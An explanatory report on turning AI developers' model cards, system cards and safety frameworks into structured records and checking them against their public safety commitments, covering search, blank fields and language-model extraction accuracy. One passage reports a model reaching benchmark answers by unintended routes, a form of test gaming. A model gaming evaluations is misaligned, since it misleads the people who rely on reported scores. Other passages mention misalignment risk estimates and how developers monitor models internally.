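# Extracting comparable facts from AI developers' documentation and checking them against their commitments

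## What AI developers publish and what they have promised

Companies that build large AI models publish documents describing what a model is for, how it scored on tests, which dangers the company looked for before release, and what it did about the ones it found. They have also made public promises about this work, at first voluntarily and since August 2025 partly because the law requires it. Checking whether a developer kept its promises means comparing them with its documents. This is difficult because the documents are long and have no common format, many of the promises are vague, and developers revise both after publishing them. Researchers therefore turn the documents into records with fixed fields, and the promises into tests that such a record can pass or fail.

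### The documents

A model card is a developer's description of one model: its intended uses, training, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a card of one to two pages to accompany any trained model. The proposal was a response to uneven performance across groups. Commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and people learned of this only after the systems were in use. The paper therefore asked for results broken down by group, in a template of nine sections from model details to caveats. Its two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, both tiny by present standards. The paper already acknowledged that the information on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

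Developers now post thousands of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 of them for *AI Transparency Atlas*. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only roughly 65% included any information on safety evaluation, and often not much. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

A system card is a longer release document that also covers the deployed system, its safeguards and its safety tests. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises throughout the chain from data to product, not only in the model. Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, tentatively identifies the 2022 card for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as the first, followed by GPT-4's in March 2023. The developer writes the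 card and normally publishes it with the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, for automated AI research, for cyberattack skills and for ordinary harmful requests. It contains both scores and judgements. One judgement is that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The card refers readers to a separate risk report for the reasoning behind that change, and to the company's safety policy and a compliance framework for the areas of risk, so checking the estimate may require four documents. The card also mentions outside testing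 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a third-party result, meaning one from someone independent of the developer, but it is reported here in a first-party document.

Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently. Anthropic lists its system cards on its developer site under the heading "Model cards". Google calls its documents model cards, but Mamirov and colleagues found sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety in the one for Gemini 3. Sidhpurwala and colleagues identify "Transparency Notes" as Microsoft's nearest equivalents. They also count 22 system cards from Meta, many of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. A search for "system card" would therefore miss Microsoft's notes and return Meta's explanations of its feeds.

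Technical reports come from the research team that built the model and resemble scientific papers. They appear at release or later, and are the most likely place to find the model's architecture, training method, benchmark tables and sometimes training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP). Not every developer writes one. Mamirov and colleagues observe that some publish brief cards and others extensive reports, because no authority has set what developers must include.

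A safety framework is a published policy, covering the whole company rather than a single model, on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts: evaluations meant to draw out everything a model can do, capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and a range of responses up to a pause. A framework's version number matters because the policy can change often. The index in METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4 in 2026, two of them from the same month.

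Blog posts are the least formal source and the quickest to appear. Launch posts are mostly marketing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices ($8 per million input tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text), speed and impressive feats, with safety as one section among several. Launch posts do establish a release date, which many promises depend on. Some other posts contain facts that don't belong in any single model's card. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research and monitors the ones its own staff use. Summary pages are similar to blog posts. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into short tables, which are convenient but one step further from the evidence.

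Change logs list the corrections that a developer makes to a document after publication. In the log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, drops from 70.7% to 70.6%. The log also narrows the scope of a promise. The first version applied it to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the company corrected this to "all future frontier models", the wording of its original commitment. A record made from the first version would have the wrong score and the wrong scope for the promise, so a record needs the date of the version as well as the title.

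### The promises

The first major set of commitments came in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration; eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting model weights, and publishing a report for every significant new model release. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September version replaced the industry frontier with the company's own most advanced model. The September wording would therefore cover the next improved model from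 a firm that trails the leaders, even if that firm never released one that passed the industry frontier.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations signed a second set of commitments. The text, which the AGORA archive reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House items almost one for one and adds an important new commitment. Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If no mitigation could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the signatory would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025.

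The frameworks that followed are sets of promises, most of which commit the company to a particular action if a model has a particular capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's mitigations are not enough. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025. Many of the measures remain voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework, so anyone checking its conduct has to use the version in force at the time.

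Two jurisdictions have since turned parts of this into law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. According to the National Law Review, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

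The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page presents the code as a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies can sign individual chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. The Act's duties began in August 2025, with enforcement starting one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

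### From document to verdict

Checking a promise takes six steps. The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is a fair example because it is one of the simplest of these promises.

1. **Find the documents.** For each signatory, collect whatever might be a safety framework. Titles vary, and Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy" contains neither "safety" nor "framework".
2. **Extract the values.** Fill in a schema, which is a fixed list of fields with types and units: publication date, version, risks covered, thresholds. Each value should keep its evidence span, the exact passage or table cell it came from.
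3. **Make them comparable.** Dates are easy. Thresholds are not, because the Seoul text lets one company define them by what a model can do and another by an estimate of risk.
4. **Restate the commitment as a test.** For instance: by the opening of the French summit in February 2025, the company had published a document that names a severe risk and sets a threshold for it. Researchers call a narrow question of this kind, with a stated standard of evidence, an indicator. Somebody has to decide here whether a framework that a company has announced but not released should count.
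5. **Compare** the record with the test.
6. **Reach a verdict:** met, not met, not yet triggered, or no public evidence either way. The pledge to publish had a deadline, so it came due for everyone. The pledge not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds stays untriggered until some model gets there.

The steps are worth the trouble because a list of companies with frameworks is a good place to start but cannot by itself show whether a signatory kept its promise. Bengio and colleagues list 12 companies with frameworks, including ten of the 16 original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are not on the list, but their absence proves little because the list is a minimum ("at least 12"). Nor does being on the list show that a company met the deadline, because the list dates from nine months afterward. More than half of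 the frameworks on it came out in 2025, some of them perhaps too late.

Errors in one step also carry into later steps. If each of the six steps were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent and never cancelled out, the final verdict would be right about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but it is a reason to measure each step separately.

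For extraction, and for search too, the usual measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported findings that are right; recall is the share of true findings that get reported. Suppose a system card contains 20 facts that belong in the schema. A program returns 18 values, and 15 of them are right. Its precision is 15/18, or 83%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Three values in the record are wrong, and five facts from the card have no correct entry. (Some papers merge the two measures into one, F1, their harmonic mean, here 0.79.)

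A program can score well on precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. If it returned only the five values it was surest of, out of 20 facts, and all five were correct, it would score 100% on precision and 25% on recall. When checking promises, a wrong value can put a false statement about a company on record, whether favourable or unfavourable, while a missed value can make a company look silent about something it disclosed deep in a long document. The missed value is arguably the more insidious mistake, because an empty field gives a reviewer no passage to check. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many facts there were to find, which takes a gold set, a sample that people have carefully labelled by hand.

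### Disclosed, true, compliant

Correctly extracting a fact establishes what a developer disclosed, meaning what it made public itself, but not whether the disclosure is true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gave a best single-agent score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. The company later improved its detection of cheating, found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, marked them wrong and lowered the score to 74.01%. A reader who copied 74.72% from the original card would have extracted it correctly, but could not have known from the card alone that it was too high.

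The most common mistake in judging whether a developer kept its promise is misreading its silence. Wang and colleagues, who used companies' own public material to score 16 of them on the White House commitments, stress that a company may keep a promise without publishing anything about it. They read only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, as requiring publication. That is slightly too generous to the companies, since the text under the first commitment also promises disclosure of red-teaming and safety procedures. But for a commitment like insider-threat detection, a lack of documents is no evidence of a breach. The Seoul text goes further and allows signatories to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

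Conversely, a developer can describe its tests fully and honestly and still have broken its word, if it had promised to run different tests or to run them before release. California's statute separately requires a large developer to publish a framework, to comply with it, and not to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A company that publishes an excellent framework, ignores it and admits this would violate only the second requirement.

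## Finding the documents, and telling "not disclosed" from "not found"

Collecting the documents is the first of the six steps, and it also determines what a blank in the finished record can mean. If a reviewer finds no whistleblower policy for a company, the blank is evidence that the company hasn't published one only if the search was thorough. Otherwise, the reviewer may have missed it. Later readers can't tell how thorough the search was unless the reviewer recorded where and how they looked.

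A serious complaint can depend on whether a document was published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for "loss of control" dangers. Anyone making a complaint like that needs to have looked everywhere the document might be.

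### Building a search

Researchers first need to know whose documents to look for. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The team asked the research modes of three chatbots which agents mattered and got 95 candidates. They then compared the list with three existing catalogues and consulted two experts on the Chinese market to catch products the rest of the team might overlook.

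The next step is to list the official sources to search. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their main model. For the six companies that did not fill in a report themselves, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. They left out journalism because a news report may be biased and the company may never have confirmed it. Wang and colleagues followed the same rule in scoring the White House commitments and also excluded leaks, partly so that each company would control its own score. This is fair to the companies, but a practice widely known in the field from press reports can still be left blank in the results.

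Within those sources, the usual unit of work is one company paired with one indicator. Wang and colleagues had 480 such pairs (16 companies and 30 indicators) and worked in three stages. They first collected each company's main documents by hand. Next, they used a script to put the same templated question about every pair to Perplexity, a search service built on language models. They asked what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit under the indicator, with links, and a person opened every link returned. Finally, they pooled the sources from the first two stages for scoring. They had also considered search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but found Perplexity best at turning up relevant documents they didn't already have.

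A template helps comparability, since every company gets the same question. But this one is slanted, because it prompts for things a company has done that might fit an indicator and not for evidence to the contrary. The 2023 cut-off could also exclude an older policy that is still in force. Wang and colleagues used the tool to supplement their manual search, which limits the effect of these problems.

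Researchers should archive every page that the record relies on, because the live page may change. Staufer and colleagues archived all their web sources, and told annotators to link to the exact passage and give timestamps for videos. A useful copy includes its web address, the time of capture and a hash (a short string, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters even one character). A log kept with the copies should list the queries run, the sites searched, the dates, the results a person rejected and the pages that failed to load. Wang and colleagues published their search scripts and compiled sources, so anyone who doubts a zero result can retrace the search.

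Researchers can also ask developers for information instead of searching for it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list four drawbacks of the public search used for the index's first edition. Researchers may miss scattered information, and some passages may relate only indirectly to an indicator, which makes scoring more subjective. Searching also gives companies no chance to disclose more, and it takes substantial resources. For the second edition, they therefore asked developers to submit reports. Fourteen of 19 agreed, and they disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that had not been public before, so no search could have found it. A year later only seven of 23 companies agreed, and Wan and colleagues went back to searching for public information on six of the others.

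A blank in a company's own report isn't comparable to a blank left after researchers searched for the information. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as companies whose information the researchers had to find. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in disclosure, since a company unwilling to fill in a report may be unwilling to disclose things generally. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open model weights or a change log. On these, the self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This much narrower gap suggests that a good part of the overall difference comes from the method. A record therefore needs a field for whether each value came from a search or directly from the company.

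### What a blank can mean

Staufer and colleagues gave their annotators separate codes for different kinds of absence. "None found" means the annotator found no public information, "None" means confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" means the question doesn't fit the product. Annotators could also write "UNSURE" where information might exist somewhere. The finished index has no information in 227 of its 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). The researchers sent companies their draft entries, explained what "None found" meant and allowed about a month for corrections, but received only four substantive replies about the 30 products. Most of the blanks therefore rest only on the annotators' search.

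A yes-or-no score loses these distinctions. In the White House study, a zero can mean that the researchers found a document and judged it insufficient, or that they found no document at all. In the first case, the company could fix its score by adding a paragraph. In the second, it may never have addressed the subject. Full marks can also mean different things. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking and provenance of audio and images, but only eight of the 16 make models that produce audio or images. The other eight got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The average score was 92.2% across all 16 companies and 83.9% across the eight that make such models.

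Sometimes the developer doesn't have the fact. A company that trains its model on a rented cloud may not know how much energy the training took. Wan and colleagues award the point if the company says it doesn't know and names the party that would. A program that searches only for a number of kilowatt-hours would leave the field empty and miss this disclosure.

A value can also disappear between editions of an index. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 index but none of them in 2025. The two editions scored different models, Jurassic-2 and then Jamba-1.6, so the company may not have removed anything, and the old figures still apply to Jurassic-2. A schema with one row per company would either carry an outdated figure forward or record a deletion that may never have happened. Using one row per model avoids both errors by keeping the Jurassic-2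 figures and leaving the Jamba-1.6 fields blank.

A search can also miss documents that exist. Wang and colleagues found that companies often deprecate documents or bury them several layers deep in their sites. Language is another cause of missed documents. US companies outscored the two Chinese ones in the 2025 index, mostly on downstream matters such as usage and accountability, and Wan and colleagues concede that searching Google in English may explain some of the difference. To offset this, a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek. If a script skips an indicator after a timeout to avoid losing the whole run, it has to record "search failed" in that field, or readers will later mistake the timeout for non-disclosure.

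A blank is less likely to mean "not disclosed" when most companies publish the fact. Suppose a search covers 1,000 companies and finds 85% of what they have published. If 500 of them publish a certain fact, the search misses 75, so 500 of its 575 blanks (87%) are companies that did not publish it. If 900 publish it, the search misses 135, and only 100 of the 235 blanks (43%) are correct. The blanks most worth rechecking are therefore those where nearly every other developer has a value. Errors in these also tend to be the most embarrassing for the company.

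### An agent against a human team

The 85% in that example is invented, because measuring how much a search misses takes a lot of work. Wan and colleagues partly measured it by having an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. The test covered all 100 indicators for the six companies that had not submitted reports (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), for a total of 600 company-indicator pairs.

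The researchers built the agent on Claude 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For each company and indicator, the program gave the model the indicator's name, definition and detailed criteria, an example of a good disclosure, and a list of the company's own web domains, including its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub. The model could run up to ten searches per indicator within those domains, refining each query based on the last. A second tool extracted text from PDF files. They prompted the model to read model cards and technical reports in full instead of relying on search snippets. The model had to return a fixed set of fields: a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, the evidence with web addresses, the missing information and a justification. The researchers used the evidence, missing information and justification in their comparison, but not the agent's scores. People decided every score in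 the published index.

Annotators from the team reviewed the findings for each indicator and marked either the two sides as equivalent or one side as having found more.

| Company | People found more | Of these, upstream | Agent found more | Of these, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
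| Mistral | 6 | 0 | 17 | 12 |
| xAI | 4 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Mean | 8.0 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 8.7 |

The human team's work had taken weeks. For each company, the agent missed information the team had found on 4 to 16 indicators, and found more than the team on 8 to 17. The agent did better overall for five companies and tied with the team for Alibaba. Across all 600 company-indicator pairs, the team did better on 48 and the agent on 78. The two were equivalent on the other 474, presumably including many where neither found anything.

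People and the agent were good at finding different things. Upstream indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. The agent added information on at most one upstream indicator per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts sit in a few long documents that need close reading. Downstream indicators concern distribution, usage policies and what happens after release. Those facts are scattered across help and policy pages, and by running ten searches per indicator, the agent found a good deal that people had overlooked.

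Where there was upstream material to find, the agent may have been weaker than its mean of 2.8 misses per company suggests. Twelve of its 17 upstream misses came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, the companies for which a Chinese speaker had done extra work on the human side, so language may account for some of them. There was little for the agent to miss at the other four companies, since Midjourney and Mistral scored on none of the 34 upstream indicators, and Anthropic and xAI scored on at most three.

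The team's errors were mostly omissions. The agent omitted things too, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and its verbose answers made this problem worse. Identifying those passages often took someone who knew the field well. Wan and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant passages the agent returned, so the experiment gives no figure for its precision.

It also doesn't yield recall in the strict sense, because there was no gold set and nobody knows what both sides missed. Ecologists have a method for estimating this kind of number when they count animals. Suppose people find 50 facts and the agent finds 45, with 36 in common. People have found 36 of the agent's 45, or 80%. If they find about 80% of all facts, there are around 62, and both sides missed three or four. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, a fact that is hard for one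 side to find is probably hard for the other, so the estimate would be too low, but still better than none. The published counts don't allow this calculation because they combine indicators where both sides found the same thing with indicators where both found nothing.

Claude 4 is well behind the models of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what an agent could do now, especially in reading long documents. The closest thing to a newer test is Staufer and colleagues' check of their own index with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each product and field, the model searched for primary sources. A second call turned the findings into a proposed entry with citations, a confidence rating and any discrepancy from the human entry. A person compared the two entries and verified every source. The procedure is sensible, but Staufer and colleagues don't report how often the model caught a real mistake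 or raised a false alarm. The prompt also contained the human annotation, so the model was checking an answer rather than finding one, which is easier and more likely to end in agreement.

### Pages that move and change

Even a perfect search captures only what was online the day it ran. In early 2025 Anthropic removed several of its White House commitments from its transparency hub, a change that the Midas Project noticed and OODA Loop reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) added that Jack Clark, a co-founder, had since said the company still intended to honour them. A record based on the live page would have missed the commitments, and one that treated the deletion as a withdrawal would also have been wrong. The safest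 entry keeps the commitment and adds the date the text disappeared and Clark's statement. The hub now has a page on how Anthropic is meeting its voluntary commitments, marked "Last updated July 23, 2026". The date shows that someone edited the page, but seeing the earlier wording requires an archived copy.

Replacing a policy openly causes a different problem, since both versions are genuine. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it dropped the core promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. A checker who judged a 2025 model by the 2026 text would miss that promise. Anthropic had also published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law shortly before it took effect.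 A checker who stops at the first safety framework they find will miss the other, and the detailed promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't legally binding.

It can be unclear which model a document describes. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson answered that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, anyone who relied on Google's answer to fill in a record that week would have attached the wrong card. Gallagher writes from the Midas Project's side of the dispute. Whether or not her inference is correct, the record should have fields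 for the exact model version and for who identified it.

Software for catching edits predates these models. Willison (2009) described TOSBack, an Electronic Frontier Foundation tool that tracked 44 website policies and highlighted changes. The method has hardly changed since. A program fetches the page on a schedule, strips out menus and advertisements, compares the text with the last copy and shows a person the difference.

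Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection applies this to 48 generative AI services. It covers 141 documents, which the program checked twice a day from a server in London. The location matters because a site may show different text to visitors from other countries. The collection began as a law-school project at Sciences Po in Paris, and volunteers later took it over. According to its page, tracking ended on 1 December 2025, so the collection doesn't include Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Trackers also break and leave gaps, and the page includes a request for help restoring "failing terms".

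ConductAtlas, a commercial service, was monitoring 59 AI platforms in the autumn of 2026. Recent changes in its *AI governance observatory* included a rebranding of xAI's terms of service from "xAI" to "SpaceXSI". A query template that still used the old name could start returning blanks from that day. The same feed lists a new date on a privacy policy from Cursor, a coding tool, so a person still has to pick out the edits that matter.

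Both services mostly cover terms of use and privacy policies, which contain few promises about dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks safety policies, recording both changes and alleged violations. Comparing two dated copies is enough to show whether a text changed, but whether a developer violated a promise also depends on how someone interprets it.

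## Extracting fields from documents with language models

Developers rarely put the same fact under the same heading. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the cards they read, about nine for every card. When they grouped the names by meaning, they found 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training, and eight even for the licence, which is normally a one-line fact. A program that looks for one fixed heading will leave a blank for every developer that chose another, and a list of all 97 usage headings would still miss any new ones.

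Language models can recognise a passage by its meaning rather than its exact wording. But they also introduce errors that a keyword search never makes, such as supplying a number that isn't in the document. Much of the procedure for using them is designed to catch those errors or make them easy for a person to catch.

### From a PDF to a record

Most system cards are PDF files. A PDF stores the position of characters on a page, often without recording which row or column a number belongs to. Parsing turns the file into text that keeps its headings and tables. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that write model cards from research papers, used a text-recognition model to convert each paper into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables. Later steps can't recover information lost in parsing. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) acknowledge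 in *AdaQE-CG* that their card-writing system can't extract information from figures and tables, where many of a system card's test results appear. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) collected scores from the official technical reports of 117 AI models, using fixed rules for clearly structured tables and manual review for irregular ones.

A long text may then need splitting, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. *MetaGAI* splits papers into chunks of 1,024 tokens, overlaps neighbouring chunks by a tenth and moves each boundary to the end of a sentence. *AdaQE-CG* makes each section of the paper one chunk. With either method, a chunk can lose its context, for example when a table's caption names the model but the table is in the next chunk.

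Splitting also requires choosing which chunks to read for each field, and this step is error-prone. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 276 decisions about whether a chunk was relevant to a field, using only decisions on which their human annotators had agreed. The best model ranked a relevant chunk first 63.5% of the time, and its top five chunks contained 47% of the relevant ones. Two programs that rank chunks by similarity of meaning put a relevant one first less than 14% of the time. If the model misses a relevant chunk, the record may have a blank field even though the document contains the information.

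It is therefore better to give the model the whole document if it fits. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026), a test of extracting results from machine-learning papers, found that models given full papers beat older systems designed around filtering the text. The limit on input length still matters when a developer's files are large. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the files of 48 models. It failed at first on 22 of them, mostly because of very large vocabulary files that the team then had to condense or remove.

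The next step is to write the prompt, which contains the schema. Each field needs a name, a type, a unit and a definition, and an example helps. The research group Epoch AI documents its database of AI models this way, with examples from Llama 2 70B, and keeps notes on the supporting evidence and on its confidence in each record. Software can force the model's reply to follow the schema, so that a date field can't contain a paragraph. This guarantees the format but not that the content is correct. The prompt for *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) therefore also includes an instruction to copy names verbatim, which makes them easier to check.

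The prompt also has to specify what to leave out. Zhang and colleagues instruct their models to describe only the model that a paper introduces and to ignore baselines and earlier work. System cards need the same rule because they routinely list a new model's scores beside those of its predecessor and rivals. Models don't always follow such instructions. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) had to adapt its prompt to each language model before the model would reliably skip ablation tables, which report experiments with part of a system removed.

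Researchers disagree about whether one prompt is enough. The leaderboard team found that asking for all benchmark results at once was less reliable than a pipeline of several steps. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) reports the opposite from 90 papers on growing crops together. One direct prompt scored higher than a staged workflow or a team of agents with all six models tried. Part of the gap came from papers where one of the methods returned no record. On the papers where all three returned something, the staged workflow was slightly better with one model and the team of agents with another. It therefore seems sensible to start with a single prompt and add stages only if they measurably help.

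For each field, the model should return the value as printed, its unit and the span of text that supports it. Converted values should go in a separate column so that a reviewer can see whether the developer or the program did the conversion.

The model must also be allowed to return nothing. Toma and colleagues told theirs to write "Not available" or "Insufficient information" where a document had no answer. Nulls must also be kept distinct from zeros, because a model that scored 0% is different from one that nobody tested. *Benchmark Health Index* checked its entries for this error. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of metadata on Hugging Face, left gaps unfilled because it was measuring them.

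*AdaQE-CG*, by contrast, fills empty fields, such as intended use or limitations, with text based on up to ten cards for similar models, though it never transfers developers' names or contact details. This might help a hobbyist finish a card, but it would make a compliance record seriously misleading, because it would credit one developer with what others had disclosed.

Finally, a program checks that the span occurs word for word in the document and that the value occurs in the span. These simple string comparisons take almost no compute. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracted facts from criminal-court opinions, added a step that aligns the model's output with the original text after the model occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. It is harder to check whether the span supports the value, and a person or another model has to do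 it.

### One passage, four mistakes

Suppose the system card for an invented family of models, Heron 2, contains this passage:

> We trained Heron 2 Large on 12.4 trillion tokens and Heron 2 Mini on 900 billion. On our virology test, Large answered 61% of questions correctly and Mini 38%. An outside firm will test both models for cyber misuse before general release.

A correct record for Heron 2 Large would look like this:

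| Field | Value | Unit | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12.4 trillion | tokens | "We trained Heron 2 Large on 12.4 trillion tokens" |
| Virology test | 61 | % correct | "Large answered 61% of questions correctly" |
| Third-party cyber test | planned | status | "An outside firm will test both models for cyber misuse before general release" |
| Training hardware | null | none | none |

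The null in the last row is justified only if the program has read the whole card and not just this passage.

A language model might enter 900 billion tokens for Large when that figure belongs to another variant. Both string comparisons would pass the error, because the number and the span around it are in the document. One defence is to require every span to name the variant, or to store a second span that does. Deciding which model a text is about can be difficult even in short documents. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of thousands of papers that evaluate AI models, needed a rule for choosing each paper's main model when working from the full text, and the rule affected 506 papers.

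A wrong unit, such as billion in "12.4 billion" or words instead of tokens, is easier to detect, provided that the program checks the unit as well as the number against the span. People make this mistake too. *Unlocking Model Insights* (Singh, Lodwal and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample card for the language model BERT that lists one training source, BooksCorpus, at 8 billion words, whereas the BERT paper gives 800 million.

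The most damaging mistake for anyone checking promises would be to record the cyber test as done, because a developer's promise to run a test could then be taken as evidence that it had kept the promise. The span is genuine and mentions an outside firm, a test and cyber misuse, but the verb is in the future tense. With a yes-or-no field, a model could easily overlook the tense and answer "yes". A status field makes the model choose between planned, under way and completed, and a date field beside it will be empty if the test hasn't happened.

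The fourth mistake is inventing the training hardware. Singh and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 often gave it as three V100 GPUs, whichever model they asked about. An invented value has no supporting text in the document, so the string comparison catches it even if the language model also makes up a quotation.

### Measured accuracy

Researchers have tested several ways of turning documents about AI models into structured records. *AutoLLM-Card* (Tian, Han and Nenadic, 2024) used handwritten grammatical rules. Singh and colleagues put questions to chatbots. Toma and colleagues built MCTidy, a tool that rearranges an existing model card under standard headings, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from a model's files and papers. Two studies used ROADMAP, a schema for describing AI models and datasets in radiology. *Automated, efficient extraction of structured metadata for radiology AI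 models and datasets* (Suri, Reddy and colleagues) used it with GPT-4o, and *Automated extraction of artificial intelligence model and dataset characteristics from papers* (Suri, Gonzales and colleagues) used it with GPT-5.

| Study | Extractor | Test material | Result | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | 100 answers about 5 models | 25% fully correct, 43% partly | an expert |
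| Tian and colleagues | grammatical rules | sentences from a hand-picked set | precision 90%, recall 88% | human labels |
| Toma and colleagues, MCTidy | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48 model cards | median 93.8% of facts kept | people |
| Toma and colleagues, MCGenie | Gemini 2.5 Pro | files of 48 models | 54% of cards free of errors | language models |
| Suri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 54 papers, 40 fields | 81.5% of fields correct, 15.5% incomplete | researchers |
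| Suri and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10 papers, 154 fields | 98% of possible points | experts |

The percentages aren't comparable with one another, since each study counted something different.

*AutoLLM-Card* uses rules to find the names of models, licences and applications in a paper and the relations between them. From the sentence "BERT was released under the Apache licence 2.0", it takes the verb, its subject and the object of "under", and returns a link between BERT and the licence. The rules are easy to inspect and can't return a licence that isn't in the text. But they cover only licences and applications, and the test was easy. The researchers used dictionaries of names to pick out 11,051 sentences from 106 papers, then kept the 235 that linked a model to a licence or an application. The 88% recall is therefore the share of links found in sentences already known to contain one. Recall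 for all the licences stated in the 106 papers is unknown, and probably a good deal lower.

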